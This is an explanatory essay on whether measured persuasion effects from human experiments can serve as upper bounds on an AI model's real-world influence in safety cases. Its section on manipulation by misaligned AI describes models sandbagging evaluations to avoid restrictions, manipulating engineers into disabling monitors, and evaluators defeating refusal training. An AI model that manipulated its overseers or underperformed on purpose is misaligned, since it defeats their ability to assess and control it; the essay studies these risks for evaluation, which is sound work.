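# Measured AI persuasion effects as upper bounds in safety cases

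## Persuasion experiments and safety cases

Persuasion experiments on AI models measure how much a conversation with a model changes what people think or do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to talk to a persuasive model or to have some other conversation, then compare the groups. A safety case is a document in which a system's developer argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular way. A developer that wants to show its model won't sway users to a dangerous degree can run a persuasion experiment and argue that the model's influence on real users will be no larger than the measured effect.

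Developers already collect these measurements. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation studies as the foundation for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The company has also added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the "Critical Capability Levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines these as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. A company that has both a measurement and a danger level needs little more to argue that the measurement is safely below that level.

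### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from heavy industry. The UK formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The older approach in industries like energy and petrochemicals was to give companies design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't push anyone to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, whose system is assumed to be unsafe until they have argued convincingly that it is safe.

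*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). In the paper's example, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and the developer must write a new case once the model improves beyond a stated allowance. The developer writes the document, someone else reviews it, and then it goes to whoever decides about release, such as a board or a regulator.

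The objective is harder to specify for persuasion because a shift in opinion has no obvious measure of harm, such as a casualty count. Even for cyberattacks, where experts understand the harm better, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) declined to set a numerical risk threshold in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They thought that tying test results to a threshold would suggest a rigor that nobody can yet deliver. The same caution applies to persuasion experiments, whose precise numerical results can make a safety case look more rigorous than it is.

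Their template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The top-level claim is too broad for anyone to check directly, for instance that the model gives no real help to cyberattackers. A test can settle the lowest-level claims, such as that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a given set of hacking tasks. Arguments connect the levels, mostly by decomposition or substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example by listing every serious way the model could help an attacker and addressing each one. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, so that failure on the hacking tasks stands in for failure at real hacking.

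Each move depends on an assumption, which appears in the template as a side-claim. Decomposition assumes that the list is complete, and substitution assumes that the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world. The template also has a slot for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim. A developer who reasons from a persuasion experiment to real-world influence is making a substitution. Most of the difficulty is in supporting the side-claim that the experiment resembles real use, or at least overestimates that influence.

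Feakins and colleagues, who belong to a doctoral training centre for safe AI systems at York, criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the method. One claim in the cyber template, about novel attacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases tend to consist of tests on a finished system and leave out the decisions made during development. An airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years, and successful test flights are only one part of its safety case. An argument from a persuasion experiment has the same weakness as other AI safety cases, because it begins with a finished model and a test result. The result still has value, but the argument depends heavily on one measurement.

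### The inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types, and later work has mostly kept their labels. An inability argument is that the model could not persuade people well enough to cause serious harm, even if it or its user tried. A control argument is that the model could cause such harm, but measures such as monitoring would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model has the ability but reliably won't use it. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. Only the inability argument matters here, because a measured persuasion effect is evidence about what a model can do.

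Goemans and colleagues state the inability claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model's refusal to manipulate people therefore doesn't support the claim, and the model must really try to manipulate people in the test.

Clymer and colleagues give a standard recipe. A red team, meaning people whose job is to think like attackers, works out how someone could cause harm with the model if there were no restrictions on it. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out the harmful plan could also do. The model has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, and the developer has to show that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has. The model must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, the red team must be roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the people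 who will actually use the model, a condition that Clymer and colleagues single out as one that may be difficult to justify.

Persuasion experiments don't fit this approach well. In a hacking test, a model either breaks into the practice server or it doesn't, and a failure is often enough for the argument. But nearly any competent model will change people's opinions a little, so a developer can't truthfully claim that its model is unable to persuade. The developer has to argue instead that the model can't persuade by more than a certain amount, which requires an upper bound on the effect.

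According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, which co-wrote the cyber template, any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe already relies implicitly on an inability argument. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because the conclusion starts to depend on whether the test captures the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model held back. These doubts hardly matter when results are far below the threshold.

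### One experiment, step by step

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far of AI and human persuaders. The team, from Oxford and the AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They preregistered all four, publishing their analysis plans before collecting data. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured charitable donations.

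In the opinion experiments, participants joined through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay (about £12 an hour here). Each participant read one of ten policy statements about the UK and rated it on three scales from 0 to 100. The average of these three scores was the participant's first rating.

Software then immediately assigned the participant at random to one of three kinds of conversation partner: one of several leading AI models instructed to persuade, a human persuader who was online at the same moment, or an AI model that chatted about something neutral and non-political. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations ran for a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes, where a turn is one message from the participant plus the reply. Participants could leave after two turns, and conversations ended after at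 most ten. The participant then completed the same three scales again, which gave the second rating.

The people in the neutral chat are the control group. Ratings change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Someone reads the statement more carefully the second time, gets tired, or slides the marker to a slightly different spot. These things happen in the control group too, and its members also spend time in a chat window, so subtracting the control group's result leaves the effect of the persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the subtraction fair because it leaves no systematic difference between the groups except the conversation.

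The comparison between AI and humans is fair as long as participants stay to the end. Around 5 percent of those matched with a partner never gave a usable second rating, and in two of the experiments this share differed between groups. The team checked whether the dropouts could explain AI's lead over the humans, and the lead remained under pessimistic assumptions.

### The measured effect

The measured effect is the difference between the groups' average second ratings, adjusted for any difference in where the groups started:

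measured effect = (mean second rating with AI − mean second rating in control) − *b* × (mean first rating with AI − mean first rating in control)

The number *b* describes how strongly first ratings predict second ratings. Suppose the AI group's average rating rises from 44 to 57, the control group's rises from 46 to 47, and *b* is 0.9. The raw final difference is 10 points. But the AI group started 2 points lower by chance, so the adjustment adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, and the measured effect is 11.8. In a large experiment, the groups start at nearly the same average, so the adjustment is small. It mainly improves precision, by removing variation due to people's different initial views.

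Hackenburg and colleagues used a fuller version of the same idea, a regression that also accounts for the issue discussed and how many earlier conversations the participant had taken part in. It also allows for some persuaders being better than others and for a participant's repeated ratings tending to resemble each other.

The effect is measured in percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on a scale from 0 to 100. If average agreement would have been 40 without persuasion and is 53.9 with it, the effect is 13.9 pp, which is a rise of about 35 percent relative to 40. Researchers also use pp for shares of people, but an effect of 13.9 pp on the agreement scale does not mean that 13.9 percent of people changed sides. Among participants in the same conversations who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking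 to the various groups of humans.

On the agreement scale, AI moved opinion by about 13.9 pp against the control group. The humans did less well:

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect against control (pp) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
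| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

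The AI figure is slightly less precise than its decimal place suggests. It is the mean of AI's effects in the first two experiments. The paper also reports that AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 pp, and adding this to the debaters' own 8.3 gives 12.9, a full point lower. A different fit of the model, which estimates AI's effect separately for each experiment, puts AI's lead over the debaters at 6.0 pp. The finding that AI was more persuasive holds in each case, but the discrepancy matters more when the figure is used as an upper bound, because the choice of calculation can shift it by about a point even before considering how persuasion might differ outside the experiment.

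### Estimates, confidence limits and upper bounds

The 8.3 pp for the elite debaters is an estimate, the best guess from the data. Repeating the experiment with new participants would give a slightly different number, and the confidence interval, 6.8 to 9.7, is a measure of how much variation to expect from sampling. If the team repeated the study many times under the same conditions and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true average effect. The top of the interval, 9.7, is the upper confidence limit. It is about two standard errors above the estimate, where the standard error (roughly 0.7 pp here) is the typical size of the sampling error.

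In a safety case, an upper bound is a value that deployed influence does not exceed. Deployed influence is the change in users' beliefs or behavior that the model causes in real use. Real use involves people who never signed up for a study and topics outside a study's list of ten. Some of these users will return to the same model every day.

The upper confidence limit on a measured persuasion effect covers only sampling error, so it isn't enough to serve as the upper bound in a safety case. With four times as many participants of the same kind, the interval would be about half as wide and the limit would drop toward the estimate, but the developer would have learned nothing new about real users. In a large enough experiment, the limit almost equals the estimate, and both can be well below the model's influence in practice.

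An upper bound measured under one set of laboratory conditions can fail under another. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to the message length and writing speed of a human debater, its persuasive effect was 4.2 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 5.5 points for the difference. A developer who had tested only the restricted AI would have obtained a seemingly sound upper confidence limit, but the same models would have exceeded it without the restrictions.

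## The argument that a measured effect is an upper bound

A persuasion experiment gives a model unusually good conditions for changing someone's mind. The researchers instruct it to persuade, pay participants to stay in the conversation, let nobody argue the other side, and measure opinions as soon as the chat ends. A deployed model usually has none of these advantages. Most people open a chatbot for help with something, and the model has no side to argue for. They can also close the window, ask a friend, or change their minds again by next week. If AI moves opinion by 13.9 points in an experiment like that of Hackenburg and colleagues, it seems safe to assume that it will move ordinary users by less.

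### The premises

Written out for a safety case, the argument runs like this:

1. The experiment correctly measures how much a conversation with the model changes people's opinions or choices, compared with a control.
2. The model tried to persuade, and did so about as well as anyone could get it to.
3. The setting favored persuasion at least as much as real use does, because participants paid attention, heard no rival and answered immediately.
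4. The participants were at least as easy to persuade as the model's users, on matters at least as easy to shift.
5. Where real use makes the model more persuasive than it was in the experiment, the developer has added enough margin to cover the difference.
6. The measured effect plus the margin is below the level at which influence becomes dangerous.

Therefore, the model's deployed influence is below the dangerous level.

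This argument is attractive because the experiment doesn't have to resemble real use. Predicting deployed influence would require a developer to reproduce the habits of millions of users, but an unrealistic experiment can provide an upper bound as long as it overestimates the effect. Random assignment and a large sample make the measurement itself reliable, and the claim about attention, rivals and timing is plausible on its face. But the experiment alone can't show that the model persuaded as well as it could, or that the participants were as persuadable as the users.

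The comparison with everyday use also assumes that nobody has told the deployed model to persuade. A political campaign or a scammer can write the same kind of instruction as the researchers, and models often comply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. For deliberate misuse, the developer therefore can't argue that the experiment overestimates influence because its model was told to persuade, and has to rely on attention, rivals and timing instead.

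### What makes the inference valid

The reasoning from experiment to deployment can be written as a sum:

deployed influence = measured effect + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ

Each *d* is the change in the effect from replacing one condition of the experiment with its counterpart in real use. The conditions are replaced one at a time until all of them match real use. If persuasion fades over time, the *d* for measuring later is negative. If users who come back every day are influenced more, the *d* for repeated conversations is positive. The measured effect plus a margin *m* is an upper bound on the effect in real use when the *d*s sum to at most *m*.

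The argument is strongest when every *d* is zero or negative, because the developer then needs no margin and doesn't have to know the size of any *d*. If even one *d* is positive, the developer has to know how large it could be. Suppose the measured effect is 10 points, real users are less attentive than participants were, and a better prompt could raise the effect by as much as 4 points. The upper bound is then 14 points. The developer can't use the lower attention to offset the 4 points, because it might reduce the effect by almost nothing. To lower the bound to 12, the developer would need evidence that lower attention always reduces the effect by at least 2 points.

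The *d*s also depend on each other. A better prompt might add 4 points with strangers in a survey but 6 with users who already trust the model. An experiment that varies only the prompt measures the first number, but the safety case depends on the second. Sampling error is easier to handle because the developer can start from the upper confidence limit instead of the estimate.

The table lists the main differences between experiments and real use and the error each probably introduces. "Too high" means the measured effect overestimates deployed influence, as an upper bound must. "Too low" means it underestimates that influence, so the developer has to add margin.

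| Difference | In the experiment | In real use | Likely error in the measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's aim | Researchers tell it to persuade | Most users want help, but a manipulator can give the same instruction | Too high for ordinary use, none for misuse |
| Attention | Payment keeps people in the chat | Users leave when they like | Too high |
| Rival voices | Nobody argues back | Friends, news and opponents do | Too high |
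| Timing | Researchers measure at once | The effect may matter months later | Too high if it fades |
| Persuasive skill | Often only a prompt | Someone may fine-tune the model or select its most persuasive replies | Too low |
| Changes after testing | One fixed version | The developer adds tools and updates | Too low |
| Repetition | One conversation | Some users return every day | Too low |
| Familiarity | The model talks to a stranger | It may remember the user, who may trust it | Too low |
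| People | Volunteers from survey sites | Anyone, including vulnerable people | Unclear on average, too low for the most susceptible |
| Subject and place | A few topics in a few countries | Any topic in any country | Unclear |
| Outcome | A rating or a small choice | Votes, savings, medical decisions | Unclear |
| Control group | A neutral chat, or sometimes one-sided reading | No attempt at persuasion | None with a neutral chat, too low with one-sided reading |

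Most of the reasons to trust the bound are in the first four rows, and these are the ones that come to mind first. But even many reasons to think that an experiment favored the model can't establish a bound if one of the other differences is large and nobody knows how large.

### Four meanings of bounded influence

A developer that claims its model has "bounded influence" could mean any of four things:

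- The average effect of one conversation is below some limit. This concerns the typical change across everyone who has such a conversation, and some of them may change much more than others.
- The cumulative effect on one user is below some limit, even if that person talks to the model every day for a year.
- The effect on the most affected users is below some limit, so that hardly anyone undergoes a drastic change of belief or behavior.
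- The effect on a population is below some limit, such as the number of votes that the model could shift in an election.

A standard persuasion experiment provides direct evidence only about the first claim. To estimate the cumulative effect, a developer also needs to know how the effects of successive conversations add up and how quickly they fade. To estimate the effect on the most affected users, it needs to know how much the effect varies between users. To estimate the effect on a population, it needs to know how many users there are, whether the model pushes them all in the same direction, and whether they then persuade each other.

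These are easy to mix up in a safety case, because the measurement is usually an average and the danger is usually defined in other terms. Google DeepMind's danger level for manipulation is an example. The September 2025 version of its framework covered models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes the risk as misuse that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Both versions describe what a manipulator could do to many people, and neither specifies a shift in points on an opinion scale. Before comparing a measured effect with such a level, a developer has to work out how large an average shift would be enough for large-scale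 harm.

### An inability argument for manipulation

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts Clymer and colleagues' inability argument to manipulation. It covers models that an AI company uses internally and that might manipulate the company's employees. The argument has a direct and an indirect form.

In the direct form, the developer has the model attempt manipulation in scenarios that approximate its real setting, and shows that it fails. Unlike most tests of dangerous capabilities, this one is realistic only if it uses human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest comparing the model with human manipulators to judge whether its ability is significant. Developers normally train models not to manipulate people, so the evaluator first has to get around this training. The evaluator can use a version of the model trained only to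 follow instructions, train the model further to bring out manipulation, or look for prompts that defeat its refusals. The argument holds if the model's success rate across a wide range of settings and people stays below a threshold fixed in advance.

The model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that recognizes a test could hold back to avoid further restrictions, and this is especially awkward here because deceiving the evaluators is itself a form of manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues propose several checks but caution that these do not yet give complete assurance. Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs of monitoring to see whether the model suddenly does better when it seems unobserved. They can add random noise to the model's parameters, which should make a weak model gradually worse but may at first improve a model that is holding back.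 They can also force variation in the model's answers, which makes consistent underperformance harder to sustain.

The indirect form of the argument is that the model lacks some skill that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues name three candidates: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and want). They consider this form weaker because the list has to cover every way the model might succeed. A model that reads people well but plans badly could still manipulate someone in a short conversation. They also want the thresholds to include a buffer, since tools and fine-tuning may improve the model after release.

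The direct form shares two premises with the upper-bound argument, that the test brings out the model's full ability and that the people in it represent those the model will meet. But the direct form counts successful attacks, whereas a persuasion experiment measures an average shift, and there is no obvious way to convert 13.9 points on a policy question into the probability that a model talks an engineer into switching off a monitor. Dassanayake and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested a model that manipulates people in order to disable oversight or obtain sensitive data. Existing persuasion experiments are closer to a test of one underlying skill. In 2025, before AI beat the elite debaters, Dassanayake and colleagues thought that current systems probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks, so inability arguments would be enough for the time being.

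### Google DeepMind's use of human experiments

Google DeepMind comes close to using human persuasion data as an upper bound. Under its framework, a model that hasn't reached any of the listed capability levels counts as an acceptable risk because it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is effectively an inability argument. A supplemental safety case is needed only once a model reaches a critical level, so for a model below that level, the company can rely on the test results without writing down why they should carry over to real use.

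Under the framework, the company sets an "alert threshold", based on test results, expert judgment and other information, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. This "safety buffer" is meant to cover progress between assessments. If the company wanted to treat a measured effect as an upper bound, it would need a separate allowance for the gap between laboratory and real use. The framework also acknowledges that outsiders may work harder to bring out a model's abilities than the company does in its tests, and that this calls for conservative evaluations. The April 2026 version added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some other risks, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

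*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind the company's testing of Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investment and health. Each participant first gave an opinion or preference from 0 to 100. Some then talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people. The control group read a set of cards instead of talking to Gemini.

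The cards were one-sided too. If reading them moves people by 6 points and talking to Gemini moves people by 10, comparing the groups shows a difference of only 4. The study measures how much more persuasive the model is than slanted cards, which may be considerably less than its total influence. In the health studies, people who talked to Gemini when it had not been instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually effective. The model may still have influenced health decisions.

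The researchers report their results as odds ratios, which complicates a bound in percentage points. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the model doubles the odds of changing sides, a rate of 10 percent in the control group becomes about 18 percent in the AI group, a difference of 8 points, while a rate of 50 percent becomes about 67 percent, a difference of 17 points. A developer therefore can't turn a ceiling on the odds ratio into a ceiling on the number of people affected unless it knows how many would have changed their minds without the model.

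Two other findings count against a single bound. Gemini was very effective on investments, less so on policy and least on health, and the researchers concluded that results in one of these domains don't predict results in the others well. Results also differed between countries on every measure in every domain. An upper bound from British participants discussing policy may not hold for British users discussing their savings, let alone for users in India.

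The comparison between the two AI groups complicates the claim that experiments exaggerate a model's influence by telling it to manipulate. In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, against 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet on most measures, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Instructions to manipulate may add little to the effect of a model that already has a goal. Both AI groups had a goal, so the study doesn't show whether a model without one would have less influence.

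Akbulut and colleagues are cautious about how far their results generalize. Their experiments used only text and involved no real harm, barely touched on effects on groups or society, and didn't test the use of AI to write material for influence campaigns. A danger level based on large-scale harm would presumably have to include that last form of misuse.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It could still learn something about its models from a persuasion experiment, but the framework no longer has a danger level for persuasion to compare the result with.

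### Shanghai AI Lab's warning line

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for persuasion. The lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics like nuclear energy and gene editing with AI models, which mostly argued against the person's initial view. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation, and the core measure was how far their rating shifted toward the model's side. The success rate, or the share of conversations with a shift in that direction, ranged from 41.1 percent for Qwen 2.5 to 63.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

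The study had no control group, so it can't separate persuasion from ordinary variation in people's ratings. Someone who starts at 1 can only move up, and the study would count any such move as a success for a model arguing in favor. This probably makes the success rates too high, which is safe for an upper bound. The reported average shifts, which range from 1.83 to 2.36 points, also look too high. For Qwen 2.5, the average was 1.83 with a standard deviation of 1.42, even though about 28 percent of its conversations moved people the wrong way. With that many negative shifts, the standard deviation would have to be much larger, so the average must leave out some conversations or alter their shifts.

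Shanghai AI Lab drew a "yellow line" at a success rate of 60 percent, above which it recommends safety reviews and restrictions on use. In tests with human participants, only Claude 4 Sonnet crossed it. The lab also has a "red line" for unacceptable risks such as autonomous mass manipulation, and it concedes in its report's section on persuasion that short, single-session experiments can't fully assess this. But in the report's summary, it concludes that no model crossed any red line. For persuasion, that conclusion follows only if the single-session result is an upper bound on mass manipulation, which the lab doesn't argue in the report.

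The updated report by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but had them persuade another AI model instead of people. Success rates for reversing the target's attitude ranged from 82.2 to 98.8 percent. In 2025, the lab had found AI targets easier to persuade than humans, with average success rates of 76 percent for AI targets and 51 percent for humans. A developer might take this as a reason to treat results with AI targets as an upper bound for humans.

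The gap between success rates with human and AI targets varies too much across models for the AI-target rate to serve as a reliable upper bound on persuasion of humans. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o succeeded with 43.5 percent of humans and 89.5 percent of AI targets, while o4-mini succeeded with 54.3 percent of humans and 54.7 percent of AI targets. The supposedly easier AI targets therefore provided almost no margin for o4-mini, and Liu and colleagues ran no new human experiments to measure the margin for the newer models.

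## What a limit on an average effect leaves unbounded

A persuasion experiment estimates an average effect, so its confidence limit applies only to that average. The average may be higher on another issue or for another model. Even where it stays the same, a few users may be persuaded far more than the rest.

### Computing a confidence limit

A developer making a safety case needs to know how large the effect could be, and doesn't much care how small. This calls for a one-sided limit:

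upper limit = estimate + *z* × standard error

The multiplier *z* is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and 2.326 for 99 percent. Dividing the width of a published 95 percent interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For the elite debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the interval of 6.8 to 9.7 pp gives a standard error of 0.74 pp and a one-sided 95 percent limit of 8.3 + 1.645 × 0.74 = 9.5 pp. With a similar standard error, the limit for AI's effect of 13.9 pp would be about 15.1 pp at 95 percent confidence and 15.6 pp at 99 percent.

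In the simplest experiment, the standard error is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀), where *s*₁ is the standard deviation of the ratings in the AI group, *n*₁ is the number of people in that group, and *s*₀ and *n*₀ are the same quantities for the control group. The formula has no term for topics or prompts that the researchers didn't test. Hackenburg and colleagues' regression is more elaborate, but it treats the ten policy issues as fixed, so its intervals describe the average over those ten. The true average for ten different issues could lie well outside those intervals.

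A cautious developer might insist on 99 percent confidence instead of 95. In this example that raises the upper bound by half a point, which is little help if the model is 5 points more persuasive on a topic that nobody tested.

### Predicting a new issue, model or population

Statisticians who combine many studies have a tool for this problem, the prediction interval. People sometimes mistake a confidence interval for a measure of how much effects vary between studies, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out, when it only measures how precisely the studies pin down the mean. A prediction interval is a range for the true effect in a new study. The usual formula, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains, looks like this when only the upper end matters:

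prediction limit = average effect + *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average effect. The new quantity, τ, is the standard deviation of the true effects, or how much the studies' results would still differ if each had unlimited participants. The multiplier *t* replaces *z* and is larger when there are few studies, because a few studies give only a rough estimate of τ.

The same formula works for issues within one experiment. Suppose a developer tests ten issues and finds an average effect of 14 pp with a standard error of 0.7 pp, and that the true effects differ between issues with a standard deviation of 2 pp. The 95 percent confidence limit for the average is about 15.2 pp. The prediction limit for an eleventh issue is 14 + 1.86 × √(2² + 0.7²), or 17.9 pp. Even with unlimited participants, the prediction limit would stay at about 17.9 pp, because the true effects would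 still differ just as much between issues. The developer could also estimate the share of new issues whose effects would exceed a given danger level. For a level of 17 pp, it would be about 7 percent.

The formula gives little basis for predicting the effect in a new population. Google DeepMind found differences between the three countries in its experiments. With only three countries, *t* is 6.3, and the prediction limit for a fourth would be too high to be useful.

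*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) illustrates how far apart confidence and prediction intervals can be. It combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The models were old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is out of date. AI beat humans by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. That interval is narrow and includes zero, but about 76 percent of the variation between the comparisons reflected real differences rather than sampling error. A rough calculation from these figures, treating the 12 comparisons as equally precise, gives a prediction interval of about −0.2 to 0.3, with an upper end around three times as high as that of the confidence interval.

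If a developer knew why effects vary, it could predict where they would be large. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and whether the persuasion was a conversation or a single message. None of these made a significant difference alone. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation, but the combined analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. The analysis also implied that GPT-3-era models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, other things being equal, which is hard to believe.

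The effect of a new model is also hard to predict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GPT-4o that, as far as they could tell, were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later-stage training. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.8 pp, and the gap was 3.5 pp in a direct comparison. A tight upper confidence limit on the older version's effect would have been too low for the newer one, even though both were called GPT-4o.

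A lack of significant differences between models isn't much reassurance either. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared five models in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). When the models had to persuade subtly, their success rates ranged from 28.7 to 50.6 percent, against 20 percent by chance, yet the researchers found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons. With groups of around 80 people, the standard error on each rate is about 5 percentage points, so sizeable real differences can go undetected.

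Prediction intervals also rest on assumptions that a safety case would have to defend. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* requires the new case to be "sufficiently similar" to the old ones, roughly as if it came from the same pool. If the debaters in the 2026 experiments chose their ten issues well, people are easier to persuade on these than on most UK policy questions, and the measured effect overestimates the effect on other questions of that kind. The 707 political issues in the 2025 experiments are a much better basis for predicting the effect on a new political issue, but no better for predicting the effect of investment advice, which comes from a different pool.

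The usual formula for a prediction interval also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, which makes it unlikely to account for a rare topic on which a model is extraordinarily persuasive. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* urges caution in interpreting these intervals even where they contain the new effect about as often as they should on average. A developer would still do better to start from a prediction limit than a confidence limit, because a confidence limit on the average effect ignores how much true effects vary.

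### Average and individual effects

Each participant has either the persuasive conversation or the neutral one. Researchers can't observe what that person would have thought after the other conversation, so they can't measure the effect on that person. Random assignment lets them estimate the average effect, but not the effect on each individual.

An average shift of 14 points on a 100-point scale is compatible with very different patterns. Everyone could move 14 points, or 14 percent of people could move from 0 to 100 while the rest don't move. Half the participants could also move 38 points toward the model's position while the other half move 10 points away from it.

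Before-and-after ratings limit how much individual effects can vary. They don't reveal each person's effect, since someone whose rating rises by 30 points after talking to AI might have risen by 10 points after a neutral chat. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points in the control group and 18 in the AI group. The standard deviation of the individual effects must then be between 8 (18 − 10) and 28 (18 + 10). It is 8 if the ratings that would rise most after a neutral chat would also rise most after persuasion, and 28 if the order is exactly reversed. So the model can't have affected everyone equally, but the data are consistent with either a modest spread or an enormous one.

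The average limits extreme effects if the model never moves anyone away from the position it argues for. With an average of 14 points, at most 28 percent of people can have moved by 50 points or more, because 28 percent of people moving 50 points is enough to produce that average. By the same reasoning, at most 14 percent can have moved by 100. For a model with a million users, the first bound still allows 280,000 people to shift by half the scale.

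The bounds become much weaker if some people move the wrong way, because their negative effects offset larger positive ones in the average. If effects can range from −100 to 100, an average of 14 allows up to 76 percent of people to move by 50 points or more. Some of the wrong-way shifts in Shanghai AI Lab's tests may have been real effects.

Researchers on older media have faced the same difficulty. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) cites a small literature on the problem, including a reassessment of televised debates that uses "monotonicity" assumptions to bound persuasion. Monotonicity here usually means that a message moves nobody away from the view it argues for. A developer that wants to bound individual effects needs an assumption of this kind and should state it in the safety case. It should also publish the spread of changes in both groups,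 which it has already measured.

### Evidence from subgroups

Researchers can't measure the effect on one person, but they can measure the average effect on a group of people who share a trait. The most informative split so far is by initial opinion. In the 2026 experiments, AI persuaded 48 percent of initial opponents to support the stance, 16.5 points more than the humans did (95 percent interval 12.9 to 20.1).

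Some of these opponents would have switched anyway. The paper's main text doesn't give the share who switched in the control group, but if it was 8 percent, AI converted between 40 and 48 percent of the opponents. The range is narrow because each person either switches or doesn't, so large shifts by a few people can't make up for others not moving. A reader who knew only the 13.9 pp average would probably not guess that AI could win over about two in five opponents.

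Still, a conversion can be a small change. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 has switched sides, as has someone who goes from 10 to 90. If AI moved every opponent by 14 points, it would convert only those who started above 36. A conversion rate of 48 percent would then mean that 48 percent of opponents started that close to the middle.

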